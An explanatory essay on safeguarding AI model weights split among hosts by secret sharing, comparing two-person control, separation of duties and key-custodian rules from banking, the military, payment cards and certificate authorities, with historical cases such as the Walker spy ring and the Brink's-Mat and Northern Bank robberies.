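# Keeping Key Holders Separate: Two-Person Rules, Separation of Duties and Key Ceremonies as Safeguards for Split Model Weights

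## Splitting a secret among people who must not collude

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An owner who wants no single data centre to have a readable copy can split the weights into shares and give each share to a different host (a company that runs servers for others). Cryptographers call this secret sharing. A host learns nothing from its own share, but anyone who combines a set number of shares, called the threshold, can recover all the weights. The protection therefore depends on the non-collusion assumption, which is that fewer holders than the threshold will pool their shares. Banks, armed forces and the operators of the internet's naming system have long relied on the same assumption to protect keys and codes, and they have developed rules about who may hold which ones and who else must be present.

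Suppose an owner splits a model among hosts A, B and C so that any two shares are enough to reconstruct it. The hosts are separate companies in separate buildings, and they compete for customers. But one engineer does contract work for both A and B and has administrator access at each. That engineer can copy a share from each company and leave with the model, even though the companies haven't conspired and nobody has broken the cryptography. The cryptography cannot prevent two hosts from hiring the same person.

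### Shares that add up

The simplest scheme is additive sharing, which requires every share to recover the secret. For example, the owner of a model can store the weight 0.37 as the whole number 37 and do all arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 99, wrapping around like a clock. The owner draws two random numbers, 58 and 81, and gives the first to host A and the second to host B. Host C gets the number that brings the total to 37, which is 37 − 58 − 81 = −102, or 98 after wrapping. To recover the weight, the hosts add 58, 81 and 98 to get 237, then drop the hundreds to get 37.

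If A and B conspire, they can add their numbers to get 139, which is 39 on the dial, so they know that the weight is 39 plus C's share. But C's share could be any of the 100 numbers, and so could the weight, so they have learned nothing about it. A real system repeats this for every weight, on a far larger dial, and each share becomes a file about as big as the model. *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) uses a two-server variant, in which the secret is one server's number minus the other's, so that two clouds can evaluate a decision tree (a model made of branching yes-or-no questions) that neither can read.

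Additive sharing would stop the engineer at A and B, who has only two of the three shares needed, unless a friend at C helped. With this scheme, a fire at any one host would destroy the model.

### A line through two points

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) removed the fragility. It opens with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open it. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir replaces the padlocks with a curve. When the threshold is two, the curve is a straight line, and the scheme relies only on the fact that two points determine a line.

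The secret is still 37, but the dial now has 101 numbers, since division works properly only when the size of the dial is prime. The secret is the height of the line at position 0. The owner picks a random slope, say 25, so the line is q(x) = 37 + 25x. Hosts A, B and C receive the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 62, 87 and 112, and the last wraps to 11.

Any two hosts can reconstruct the line and find the secret. The line rises from 62 at A to 87 at B in one step, so its slope is 25, and the secret, one step back from A, is 62 − 25 = 37. A and C are two steps apart, and their heights differ by 11 − 62 = −51, which wraps to 50. Half of that is 25, so they also get 37. Host A alone has only the point 62. If the secret were 90, a line with slope 73 would pass through the same point, because 90 + 73 = 163, which wraps to 62. Each of the 101 possible secrets has exactly one line through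 A's point, and all are equally likely.

For a higher threshold t, the owner picks a random polynomial of degree t − 1. Any t points determine it, and t − 1 points leave every value of the secret equally likely. Shamir recommended making 2t − 1 shares. With three hosts and a threshold of two, if a fire destroys one share and a spy copies another, the owner can still recover the model from the two surviving shares, while the spy learns nothing from the one copied share.

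### What the mathematics counts

One of Shamir's examples is a company that signs its cheques with a key that requires three shares. Each executive has one share, each vice-president two, and the president three, so the president can sign alone. Shamir offered this as a convenience. The engineer with access at A and B can also reach the threshold alone, but nobody chose to give them that ability.

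The threshold, t, is the number of shares needed to recover the secret. Listing the hosts where each person can read a share shows how many people are needed. A group can recover the secret if its members' combined lists include at least t different hosts. If nobody has more than one host listed, any such group must have at least t members. If someone has two, fewer than t people may be enough, and with a threshold of two, that person can recover the secret alone.

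Cryptography does help with people who change jobs. Shamir pointed out that the owner can draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out fresh shares. If the new slope is 60, B's share becomes 56. An engineer who copied A's old share, 62, and later moved to B would draw a line through 62 and 56 and get 68, which is wrong. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) applies a related idea to models that many participants train and run together, each holding one piece. Random transformations keep altering the weights where the pieces meet, so pieces from different moments do not fit. In tests on billion-parameter language models, up to 10,000 such alterations left performance unchanged. Neither method protects against a person who can read two current shares at the same time.

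### Why designers assume the hosts will not collude

When designers of such systems justify the non-collusion assumption at all, they tend to point to the use of separate companies. Li and Zhang suggest two organisationally independent clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. *MORSE* (2024), a scheme for computing on shares at two cloud firms, argues more carefully that a firm revealing its shares to the other would give a competitor proof of a leak, which the competitor could use to trigger action against the firm under privacy law and take its customers. *P$^2$RAG* (2026), a design for private document search, quotes a Microsoft statement that collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly or illegal, and that attackers who break into different systems separately may have no way to coordinate.

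These arguments are reasonable for firms. But the one in *MORSE* requires a second party who receives the evidence and has a motive to use it, and the engineer with two logins gives evidence to no one. A thief who steals that engineer's credentials doesn't have to coordinate with anyone either.

In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) note that many academic papers assume non-colluding servers. They describe a developer who backs up users' secret keys by placing shares on virtual machines at different cloud providers. The providers are independent, but the developer administers all the machines, so an attacker with the developer's credentials can recover every key. The developer could cede control to separate organisations. Dauterman and colleagues consider this a good approximation of independence, because absolute separation is very hard to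 achieve in today's systems, but they object that the coordination is slow and expensive. They propose letting one developer set up the whole system in a way that users can audit. Secure hardware reports which code is running, and an append-only log records earlier versions.

The people able to combine the shares may not work for the parties that hold them. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, point out that when two parties rent machines in the same cloud data centre, one malicious employee of the cloud could see both parties' memories. For neighbouring data centres, they propose that each party have "disjoint sets of employees" to manage the machines and guard the building. The guards need to be separate too because someone who can open a server can attach hardware to it.

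### Four rules about people

Under split knowledge, each person knows only part of a key and learns nothing about the whole key from that part. The glossary definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes Shamir's case, in which anyone with one share too few learns nothing about the key except, possibly, its length. Cutting a key in half does not qualify, because someone with half of a 128-bit key has only 64 bits left to guess. The payment card industry's security standard, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, explicitly rules it out.

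Two-person control is a rule that no one may access or use an asset without a second authorized person. NIST's *two-person control* requires at least two people to keep the material under continuous surveillance, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect procedure. NIST's *dual authorization* is nearly the same rule, with the emphasis on both people being present and acting. The card industry's term, the PCI Security Standards Council's *dual control*, is wider because it also requires people who handle a key manually to divide knowledge of it. An auditor from that industry and one from a government agency may therefore mean different things by similar words.

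Separation of duties assigns the steps of a sensitive task to different roles and bars anyone from holding two of those roles. In the example from NIST's *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also prepare it. NIST treats the two-person rule as a special case, but it helps to distinguish them because two-person control puts two people on the same step instead of dividing the steps between them.

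A custodian is a named person who holds a share, a physical key, a safe combination or a credential. Disjoint custodians are groups of custodians with no person in common.

An organisation can follow any of these rules while breaking another. Suppose host A encrypts its share of the weights and makes two employees, Ana and Ben, custodians of the decryption key.

- Ana and Ben each know one random component of the key, and each types it in alone, on different days. This is split knowledge without two-person control. Ana can fit a recorder to the keyboard on Monday and collect Ben's component on Tuesday.
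- The whole key is on one sheet of paper in a safe with two locks. Ana and Ben must come together to open it, so two-person control holds, but either of them can read the entire sheet.
- A manager approves each use of the key and Ben carries it out. The duties are separate, and Ben is alone with the key.
- Host A corrects all of this, and Ana and Ben take second jobs as the two custodians at host B. Each company now follows its internal rules to the letter, and two people have the model.
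- Hosts A and B have no employee in common, but each leaves its share on a disk that any administrator can read. The custodians are disjoint, and nothing else is in order.

### One person alone, or one person in two places

Preventing one person from acting alone inside an organisation is different from ensuring that two organisations have nobody in common, but the two are easily confused. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder confused them in a classic 1975 paper, pages of which Levchenko (2017) reproduces for students in *Principles*. They advised designers to require two keys and make "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals" responsible for them, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust would be enough to compromise what the keys protect. Giving the keys to distinct individuals achieves this, but giving them to distinct organisations does so only if no individual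 belongs to both.

The table shows how the two properties combine by giving the smallest number of people who could recover a model when the threshold is two hosts.

| Access rule at each host | No person in common | One person with access at both | Same two people at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one administrator can read the share | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two people must act together | 4 | 3 | 2 |

By this measure, two strict hosts that rely on the same pair of people protect the owner no better than two lax hosts with separate staffs. If the hosts are strict and also have separate staffs, four people must collude instead of two, and each extra conspirator adds another chance that someone will refuse or the plot will be discovered.

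Existing standards deal mostly with the top and bottom rows. NIST's separation-of-duties control, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, aims to reduce abuse "without collusion", meaning abuse by a lone insider. It also says that violations can span systems and that organisations should consider all their systems. But host A can examine everything it owns without learning that Ana has a badge at host B, because finding that out requires comparing the two hosts' staff lists.

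### A key in a safe and a share in use

Much of the practical experience with these rules comes from keys that people rarely use. The holders of the internet's root key, for instance, meet a few times a year. Between meetings, a key can stay in a locked device that hardly anyone needs to go near.

The servers use their weight shares for every word the model produces. Liu and colleagues explain that servers can add shares on their own but must exchange data for every multiplication. All the servers must therefore stay up and connected. The process is also slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks of about five minutes per token (a word or part of one) for LLaMA-7B, a small language model from 2023.

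Faster methods would not change the staffing requirements. A share in constant use sits in the memory of running machines, and people patch those machines, replace their disks and respond to their alarms at night. Continuous surveillance by two competent people is easy to arrange for an afternoon, but a server hall needs two such people on every shift, all year. The number of people to keep apart also grows, from a few named custodians to all of a host's privileged staff, meaning every employee or contractor whose access would let them read or copy the share.

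## Two-person control of vaults, codes and nuclear weapons

Railways and banks used two-person control long before nuclear weapons existed, though most people associate it with officers turning launch keys in a missile silo. In *Two-Person Control* (2017), a history of the practice, Robert Pedersen of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, asks of each case what threatens the asset, how the owner has designed the control around that threat, and how the owner knows that the custodians are protecting their own access from misuse.

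### Two keys in two towns

In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway carried £12,000 in gold from London towards Paris in safes that each needed two different keys. The company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody on the train could open a safe. An employee gave a career criminal a wax impression of the London key. The criminal made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which railway staff kept in an unlocked cupboard, and the gold disappeared between London and Folkestone. The railway had considered the threat and designed a sensible control, but it had neglected Pedersen's third question. The thief obtained copies of both keys without anyone noticing, much as an engineer with access to two hosts could collect two weight shares.

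American banks feared lawsuits over items missing from safe deposit boxes, so they wanted to be able to show that their staff could not have opened a box alone. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both keys to a box while the customer was out of sight. It advised companies never to keep a customer's key and to have two people present whenever they opened or closed the vault. By 1914 an Illinois company could tell the courts that its boxes opened only with two keys or two combinations, one belonging to the customer and the other to the company.

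A model split among hosts is more like a safe deposit box than an ordinary bank vault. The customer and the company that rents out the box each hold a key. They are separate parties, and each has a reason to watch the other. By contrast, two employees with the keys to a vault work for the same bank and answer to the same manager.

Pedersen found no document dated between 1914 and 1962 that explains how the practice spread beyond finance. He suspects that other industries copied the banks.

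### No-lone zones

The earliest nuclear document that Pedersen found is a memorandum President Kennedy issued in June 1962 about permissive action links, which are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without a code. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes for them: to guard against "an individual psychotic", to keep the weapons under US legal control, to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops, and to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force. Two-person control helps mainly with the first purpose. The last requires that the guards not know the code, since captors could force them to reveal it.

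Early locks divided the code crudely. According to a 1973 Sandia report that Pedersen cites, one man set half of the code and another set the other half. On one five-digit lock, both men could see the middle digit, so each knew three digits and had only 100 possibilities left to guess. This would not meet cryptographers' definition of split knowledge, and the designers relied on each man to watch the other.

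The US Air Force surrounds nuclear weapons with no-lone zones, which nobody may enter without a second authorized person. Both people must know the task, have completed safety training, have orders to do the work, and be able to detect an incorrect or unlawful act quickly. Both must also be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, the military's scheme for judging who is fit to work near nuclear weapons.

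That programme is an answer to Pedersen's third question. A commander reviews a candidate's records, certifies that the person is fit for the job, and then keeps watching for signs of trouble. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Security*, the programme covers people who control access to weapons as well as those who handle them. The manual states that the procedures may be impractical in wartime but that their intent still applies.

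Requiring both people to understand the work can be difficult, as airlines found after March 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft. Canada and the United States soon required two people in the cockpit at all times, with a member of the cabin crew allowed to stand in when a pilot steps out. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected that the stand-in might not know how to fly and might have passed a less stringent background check. A second person can stop the first from misbehaving, but the rule also gives one more person access. In a survey by the European regulator, in which 86% of respondents were pilots, many said the rule created more risk than it removed.

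### How the Navy guards a top-secret key

Two-person integrity is the military code room version of the rule. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) applies it to top-secret encryption keys from when a unit receives them until it destroys them or passes them on. For a key on paper or in a portable device, the rule works roughly as follows.

1. Two authorized people collect the key. They stay in constant view of each other and of the key until they have locked it away, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect procedure.
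2. The safe has two combinations, A and B. Only the manager of the unit's keys and the manager's alternates may know them, and nobody may know both combinations to any one safe.
3. Nobody may change both combinations, or even test both after a change. The custodians change a combination at least every two years, after any suspected compromise, and when someone who knows it no longer needs access, unless other controls keep that person from the lock.
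4. For emergencies, the unit keeps a written copy of each combination, wrapped in foil inside its own sealed envelope. Someone inspects the envelopes every month.
5. In an emergency the commanding officer may order the safe opened, with at least two people present. Those responsible for the safe then check its contents and change the combinations as soon as possible.
6. If one person learns both combinations outside an emergency, the unit changes both, takes an inventory and reports an incident.

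The written copies are a weak point. The Navy allows both envelopes to be kept in the same single-lock safe and does not require two people to handle them, so someone who can open that safe alone can read both combinations. The foil, the seals and the monthly inspection may reveal the theft afterwards, but they don't prevent it.

The ban on knowing both combinations also applies to each safe separately, so the same two officers could be the custodians of several safes. This is harmless if the safes contain unrelated keys, but it would leave the same gap as Ana and Ben's second jobs at host B if they contain shares of one model.

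A key that a machine is using needs different treatment, because people cannot stand over it indefinitely. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1995) requires two people to handle a key together while they load it, but afterwards two authorized people need only be present in the area around the machine. The U.S. Navy also accepts substitutes for their presence, including a cage with two locks, metal bars with two locks across the equipment rack, or a camera that someone can watch constantly. A weight share on a running server is in much the same position as a loaded key, and a locked cage costs far less than two extra people on every shift. But a cage only prevents physical access, so it would not stop an administrator from reading the share over the network.

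Both services make exceptions to their two-person rules. Units in the field, for instance, need not follow them, and the Navy does not require them for keys classified secret or below.

### The Walker case

In May 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a retired Navy communications specialist. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* dates his sales of cryptographic material to the Soviets from at least 1967. The other members of his ring were his son, his brother and a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who had also handled Navy codes. There is little evidence that the Navy's two-person rule originated with this case, though it is an obvious candidate.

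In June 1985 The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported that the Navy would strictly enforce an existing rule that two people be present when secret documents were destroyed. That same month the Secretary of Defense set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, whose report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), recommended that employees generally not work alone where top-secret material was in use or in storage. Guidry's *Codes protected poorly, Pentagon panel warns* (1985) noted that the panel had found no special eligibility criteria for people who handled codes. The Defense Department had run a programme of special authorizations until 1975, but dropped it because the administrative burden seemed to outweigh the benefit.

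The most direct evidence linking two-person control to the Walker case is a Navy veteran's comment on the blog of security writer Schneier (2005). The veteran recalled that after Walker's arrest, cryptographic material required two-person control and commands divided everyone into two groups, which created "a scheduling nightmare". The Walker case probably led the Navy to extend an older practice to its codes, but the evidence for this is largely one person's memory.

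Walker recruited his accomplices from his family and friends, and a second custodian who is close to the thief offers little protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that people working under a two-person rule switch partners, to reduce complacency. Switching would also make it harder for two accomplices to arrange to be paired.

### When both custodians are honest

Early on 26 November 1983, six armed, masked men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Its vault held £26 million in gold, platinum and diamonds. Two guards held the vault keys, and each knew only part of the combination. An accomplice on the staff could not open the vault himself, but he had given the robbers a key to the front door, information about the alarm and the identities of the two guards. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards and threatened to kill them until they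 gave in. The robbers left with three tons of gold.

Two-person control had worked against the accomplice, who had inside access and a motive but still needed six armed men to get into the vault.

The gang that robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004 took hostages to coerce two officials who had keys to the vault. On the evening of 19 December, three men went to the home of one official, Chris Ward. Two of them held his family while the third drove him to the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. Other gang members, posing as police officers, had already taken control of that house, and they abducted McMullan's wife. The next day both officials went to work as usual, waited until their colleagues had left at six, and let the robbers in. The gang took £26.5 million. A court later acquitted Ward of taking part in the robbery.

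The two-person rule works against a lone thief because the thief must find a willing partner. If one custodian in a hundred would steal given the chance, and the owner pairs custodians at random, both will be willing in only one pair in 10,000. A robber with hostages doesn't need a willing custodian, because threats also work on honest people. The robber only has to threaten two people instead of one, and the rule can even help the robber by bringing both custodians to the vault at the same time.

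Better screening does not solve this problem, because someone devoted to their family would pass most character checks and still be easy to coerce. Pedersen notes that the early banking and legal documents specified honest, prudent and intelligent employees, but he found no historical practice meant to protect custodians from threats to their lives or families.

An arrangement helps against coercion if the people an attacker can reach are unable to comply. A time lock keeps a vault shut until a set hour, even for someone who has the combination. A security consultant for credit unions recommends that one employee enter the branch alone in the morning while a colleague watches from outside, with a phone line open between them. Robbers waiting inside would then catch only one of the two people needed to open the vault. If the first employee does not come back out in time to give the all-clear,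 the colleague calls the police. US missile submarines, as of 1987, relied on the number of people involved in a launch. The whole crew heard that a launch order had arrived, two teams of officers checked it, and crew members outside the launch sequence had to hand over the keys.

Splitting a model among hosts in different cities gives some of the same protection, because an attacker who coerces the staff of one host gets only one share. However, the Northern Bank gang controlled two households at once, so an organised group might be able to coerce the staff of two hosts.

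Hiding the custodians' names would help a little. The Brink's-Mat gang needed to know which guards to threaten, and an outsider might have struggled to find out. But colleagues can see who opens a vault, and a colleague told the gang. Paperwork can also reveal who the custodians are. The U.S. Navy puts the names and addresses of the people entitled to each combination on the front of the envelope that holds it. A related form goes inside the door of the safe, and because it can contain home addresses and telephone numbers, the Navy now requires staff to seal it in an opaque envelope. The names can't be kept from everyone, because someone has to compare two hosts' custodian lists to check that no name appears on both. An owner could keep the names from the public and show them to an auditor, but the auditor would then hold a list of people whom an attacker could threaten.

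### Two people in the machine room

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to apply two-person control to entire data centres. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The agency responded with 40 security measures and told Congress in June 2015 it had completed 34. Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General then visited four sites to examine seven measures that dealt with privileged access, meaning the access people need to run and configure computer systems. They published their findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

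| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Implemented |
| Count of system administrators | Implemented |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
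| Fewer people authorized to move data on removable media | Not effectively implemented |

Government Executive (2017) listed two-person access among the steps that the NSA had implemented. The auditors found that the sites followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter, but they also found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of the four sites: NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University, where the agency was a tenant. Unlocked racks make two-person access less effective, because one person can open a rack while the other is looking elsewhere. The NSA also had no guidance on managing keys and did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment in the rooms.

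Rules about rooms don't constrain an administrator who logs in from another building, so an owner also needs two-person control in software, such as the two-party approval that some AI companies require for access to model weights. Pedersen describes a stricter system by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in which two administrators work on separate copies of a machine and a change takes effect only if both make it. The researchers asked test users to plant back doors, and the system caught every one because no two users had planted the same thing. The system protects a machine from tampering but would be less useful against someone copying a weight share, because reading a file need not change anything that the system could compare.

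In June 2013 the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, officials had tracked them in a manual spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. The list of people authorized to move data on removable media had become corrupted. After the breach the agency withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply, and the number of privileged users then rose steadily. The agency told the auditors that its missions changed daily and that it had needed to act quickly. An owner who splits model weights between two hosts would need an accurate list of privileged staff from each to check that they have none in common.

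## Key custodians for hardware security modules

An owner can keep a more reliable list of privileged staff if few people can reach the secret. Banks and card processors limit this access with hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them without revealing them. When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, the keypad encrypts it, and the encrypted PIN may pass through several companies on its way to the customer's bank. At each handover, an HSM decrypts the PIN internally and encrypts it again under a key shared with the next company. The administrators of the surrounding computers therefore see only encrypted PINs.

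A processor usually keeps its working keys in an ordinary database, encrypted under one master key that stays inside the HSM. Anyone with copies of both the database and the master key could read every working key. But if the HSM burned and no copy of the master key survived, the processor could no longer decrypt its working keys. It therefore divides a backup of the master key among custodians so that no single person can use it.

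A host could protect its share of a model in the same way, by encrypting the share on disk and storing the decryption key in an HSM. Rules for key custodians would then protect the key and its backups, but not the decrypted share in the running servers' memory.

### From one master key to five smart cards

In a common design, the HSM writes shares of the master key to five smart cards, any three of which can restore it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021) sets the rules for companies that process PINs from cash machines and shop terminals. With the standard's safeguards added to this design, a master key goes through roughly the following stages.

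1. A new HSM arrives. Staff compare its serial number with one that the sender supplied separately, for example on an invoice, in case someone swapped the device on the way.
2. The HSM generates a random master key and splits it into five shares, using Shamir's scheme with a threshold of three.
3. The custodians step up one at a time. Each inserts a blank card and chooses a PIN for it out of the others' sight, and the HSM writes one share to the card.
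4. Each custodian seals the card in an opaque, numbered bag that shows any attempt to open it, and locks the bag in a separate safe. The custodian and a witness sign a log that records the time, the purpose and the bag number.
5. Years later the HSM fails. Three custodians fetch their cards and check the bag numbers against the last entries in the log.
6. They inspect the replacement HSM and its cables for anything that could record data from the cards.
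7. Each custodian inserts a card and types its PIN. The new HSM combines the three shares internally and can then decrypt the database.
8. The custodians seal the cards in new bags, log the new numbers and return the cards to their safes.
9. When the processor retires the key, staff destroy the cards in front of someone who has never been responsible for any of them. This witness signs an affidavit, which the processor keeps for at least two years.

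The processor can still recover the key if it loses any two cards or if two custodians forget their PINs. A burglar who empties one safe gets one card without its PIN. Nobody ever sees the master key, so even three honest custodians who have just restored it could not write it down.

The council is stricter about keys than about the passwords that protect them. It forbids a company to make a key by joining two halves, but if a key-loading device accepts only one password, the company may split it between two custodians, provided each half has at least five characters. The difference is probably reasonable, because a thief can test guesses at a key on any computer but has to try a password on the device itself.

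### Who may hold which card

The 2021 text is version 3.1 of the standard, and Visa's *Updates to PCI PIN Security Requirements* made it compulsory for new assessments from October 2021. Version 3.1 requires each share to have named custodians, none of whom may ever have access to enough shares to reconstruct the key.

If any two of three shares are enough to reconstruct a key, no one may ever learn more than one. A custodian who once held share A may not take over share B or C. Applied to hosts that each hold a share of the model weights, this rule would bar an engineer who once had access to host A's share from a job with access to host B's. Comparing current staff lists would miss this overlap. Issuing new shares, as Shamir proposed, would be less restrictive than barring the engineer.

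If the threshold is three of five, however, the council allows one custodian to hold two shares. A second custodian must still take part, so dual control is preserved, but two people rather than three can supply the required shares. The same rule for a model split among five hosts would let one administrator work at two of them.

The cards must also be kept physically separate, each in its own secure container that only its custodian and any designated backups can open. A desk drawer is not adequate, and neither is a single safe with a separate envelope for each custodian. The U.S. Navy accepts that arrangement for its written safe combinations, but the envelopes keep the shares separate only if people follow procedure.

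A backup custodian fills in when the primary is ill or on holiday. The PCI Security Standards Council tells companies to appoint as few custodians as possible, and gives one primary and one backup per share as an example. Both must be employees or contracted personnel, and both must sign a form that authorizes their access, sets out their duties and gives a start date. A manager also signs the form. The company must run background checks, as far as local law allows, and train custodians every year. The limits on holding several shares apply to backups as well, but the standard gives no other criteria for choosing them.

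Each backup custodian makes the key easier to recover but also easier to steal. With three shares, a threshold of two and one custodian per share, three different pairs of people could steal the key. Adding a backup custodian for each share raises the number of pairs the company must trust from three to 12, even though the threshold is still two. There are three ways to choose two shares, and four ways to choose one custodian for each.

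The council accepts contractors as custodians, and contractors are the workers most likely to have a second client. A processor that appoints an outside technician complies fully even if that technician also looks after another company's keys.

### When two custodians have the same manager

Suppose Ana and Ben each hold one of the two shares needed to restore a key, and both report to Dana, who has no card and knows no PIN. One Friday evening, Dana tells them that a device has failed, customers cannot pay, and they must bring their cards at once. If they comply, Dana alone will have decided to restore the key, even though two people took part. They may suspect something but be reluctant to refuse because Dana writes their appraisals.

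Under the standard, a group of custodians large enough to create the key "must not directly report to the same individual", so that custodians are "free from undue influence". If a key has three components and all are needed, two of the custodians may have the same manager as long as the third has a different one. With five shares and a threshold of three, no three custodians may report directly to the same manager, assuming each holds one share.

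A manager's own share also counts. If Dana and two of Dana's direct reports hold one card each, they have a quorum of three between them, which the council forbids even though only two custodians report to Dana. An auditor can check the rule by counting, for each manager, the different shares that the manager and their direct reports can access, and comparing the total with the threshold.

Sharing a manager is therefore a form of overlap between two custodians, since it makes their refusals less independent. The manager may need only a plausible emergency to get both to comply, whereas the robbers in Belfast needed hostages to make two officials open a vault.

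The word "directly" limits the protection, because two custodians can still share a more senior manager. If Ana reports to Dana, Ben reports to Omar, and Dana and Omar both report to Priya, the company complies. Priya would have to give the order through Dana and Omar, either of whom might ask why, or bypass them and attract attention. No company can remove the overlap entirely, because every reporting line ends with the same chief executive.

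A firm with too few people to give custodians different managers gets an exception, but it must still ensure that custodians do not report to each other. It must also train them not to share their components with their manager, have them sign an agreement to that effect, and teach them how to report violations. The standard sets no headcount threshold for the exception. These substitutes rely on custodians to resist their shared manager, whose influence the main rule is meant to remove.

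Separate hosts have an advantage here because two unrelated companies have no chief executive in common, but they may share a supplier. If the same contractor employs Ana to maintain servers at host A and Ben to maintain servers at host B, both could report to the same manager, Dana. The hosts could compare their lists of privileged staff and find no name on both. To find Dana, they would also have to list each person's employer and manager.

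### Certificate authorities and their witnesses

Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for websites by signing certificates that link a particular key to a web address. A browser accepts a site's certificate because its signature leads back to a root key that the browser's maker trusts. Someone who could sign with an authority's root key could impersonate almost any site, so authorities keep these keys in HSMs.

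The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) sets the common rules for certificate authorities. The forum is an association of these authorities and browser makers. An authority must create each of its signing keys in a physically secure place and inside an approved device. Staff in designated trusted roles must do the work under multi-person control and split knowledge, and the authority must log it.

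For a root key, the authority must also write and follow a script. A qualified auditor must watch the whole process, or the authority must film it. The auditor then reports on whether the authority followed its procedure. An event with a script, witnesses and a record is called a key ceremony. For the subordinate keys that an authority runs itself and uses for everyday signing, the forum only recommends the script and the witness or video.

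The auditor comes from outside the company, but the card industry's custodian rules do not require an outside witness. When a custodian removes a card from its safe, the PCI Security Standards Council requires a witness who is not a custodian of that share, but who can be a custodian of a different one. In a scheme with a threshold of two, Ana can therefore sign as the witness when Ben takes out his card, and Ben can do the same for her. If they are stealing the key together, the log will still contain every required signature. The council is stricter about destroying a key, where the witness must not be a custodian of any part of it, but can still be a colleague.

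An outside auditor is harder to recruit into a theft, but isn't wholly independent because the authority pays the auditor's fee. A video recording avoids that conflict of interest and lets others review the ceremony later, but it cannot stop anyone during the ceremony. It can also leak secrets, so it has to show what the participants do without showing the PINs they type. The card industry forbids any camera that could record someone entering a key component.

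The auditor is also present only for a short period. This gives evidence that the authority created the key properly and that no extra copy left the room that day. In the years afterwards, the authority's own staff store, back up and restore the key under at least dual control. An auditor could likewise watch a model's owner split the weights and deliver the shares to the hosts, but would not be there when an administrator later logged in to repair a server.

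Certificate authorities can reduce this later exposure by keeping their most valuable keys offline. The card industry has its own authorities for certifying payment devices. The council requires those that certify other authorities to work offline on a dedicated closed network. An authority that signs certificates for individual payment terminals may work online and let administrators connect remotely, if they prove their identity in more than one way and encrypt the connection. One person may approve a certificate request, but at least two people must enable the key that signs the certificate. The council calls this both separation of duties and dual control in the same sentence.

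### What auditors examine

The card industry's standard lists the auditor's tests beside each rule. In most of them, the auditor compares one record with another or with the contents of a safe.

| Rule | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|
| Each share has named custodians | Signed forms for primaries and backups, compared with actual access rights |
| No custodian can reach a quorum of shares | Access controls, access logs and custodians' past assignments |
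| No manager has a quorum among direct reports | Custodian assignments and the organization chart |
| Only the right custodian has opened each bag | Numbers on the bags, compared with the last log entries |
| Custodians have passed background checks | Interviews with human resources staff |

The auditor uses the bag numbers to check past access to the cards. If the log says that Ana returned her card in bag 1047, then bag 1047 should be in the safe. If the auditor finds bag 1052 there instead, somebody opened the first bag without recording it. The auditor traces the bag numbers back at least as far as the previous audit. Auditors also open a random sample of cash machines to make sure that nobody has stuck a key component inside, and they read the HSM's start-up instructions in case someone has written one there.

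The auditor reads the audited company's own forms, organization chart and logs, and interviews its staff. Neither the card industry's custodian rules nor the Baseline Requirements require a company to compare its custodians with another organization's. A company could therefore pass every test in the table while one of its custodians did the same job for a competitor.

For most keys this would be harmless, because each company's keys protect different things. But two companies share some payment keys, such as the key a processor uses to exchange PINs with a particular bank, and both may hold components of it. The council's ban on holding a quorum applies to anyone who is, or has been, a custodian of another component of "that key", and the wording doesn't limit it to a single employer. A contractor who handled one component at the bank and the other at the processor would break it. An auditor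 would need both companies' custodian forms to discover this, but the tests call only for those of the company under review.

If two companies share a key and one learns that someone has compromised it, the standard already requires that company to notify the other and include a damage assessment. Exchanging custodians' names as well would add little paperwork, though both companies would have to keep the lists confidential.

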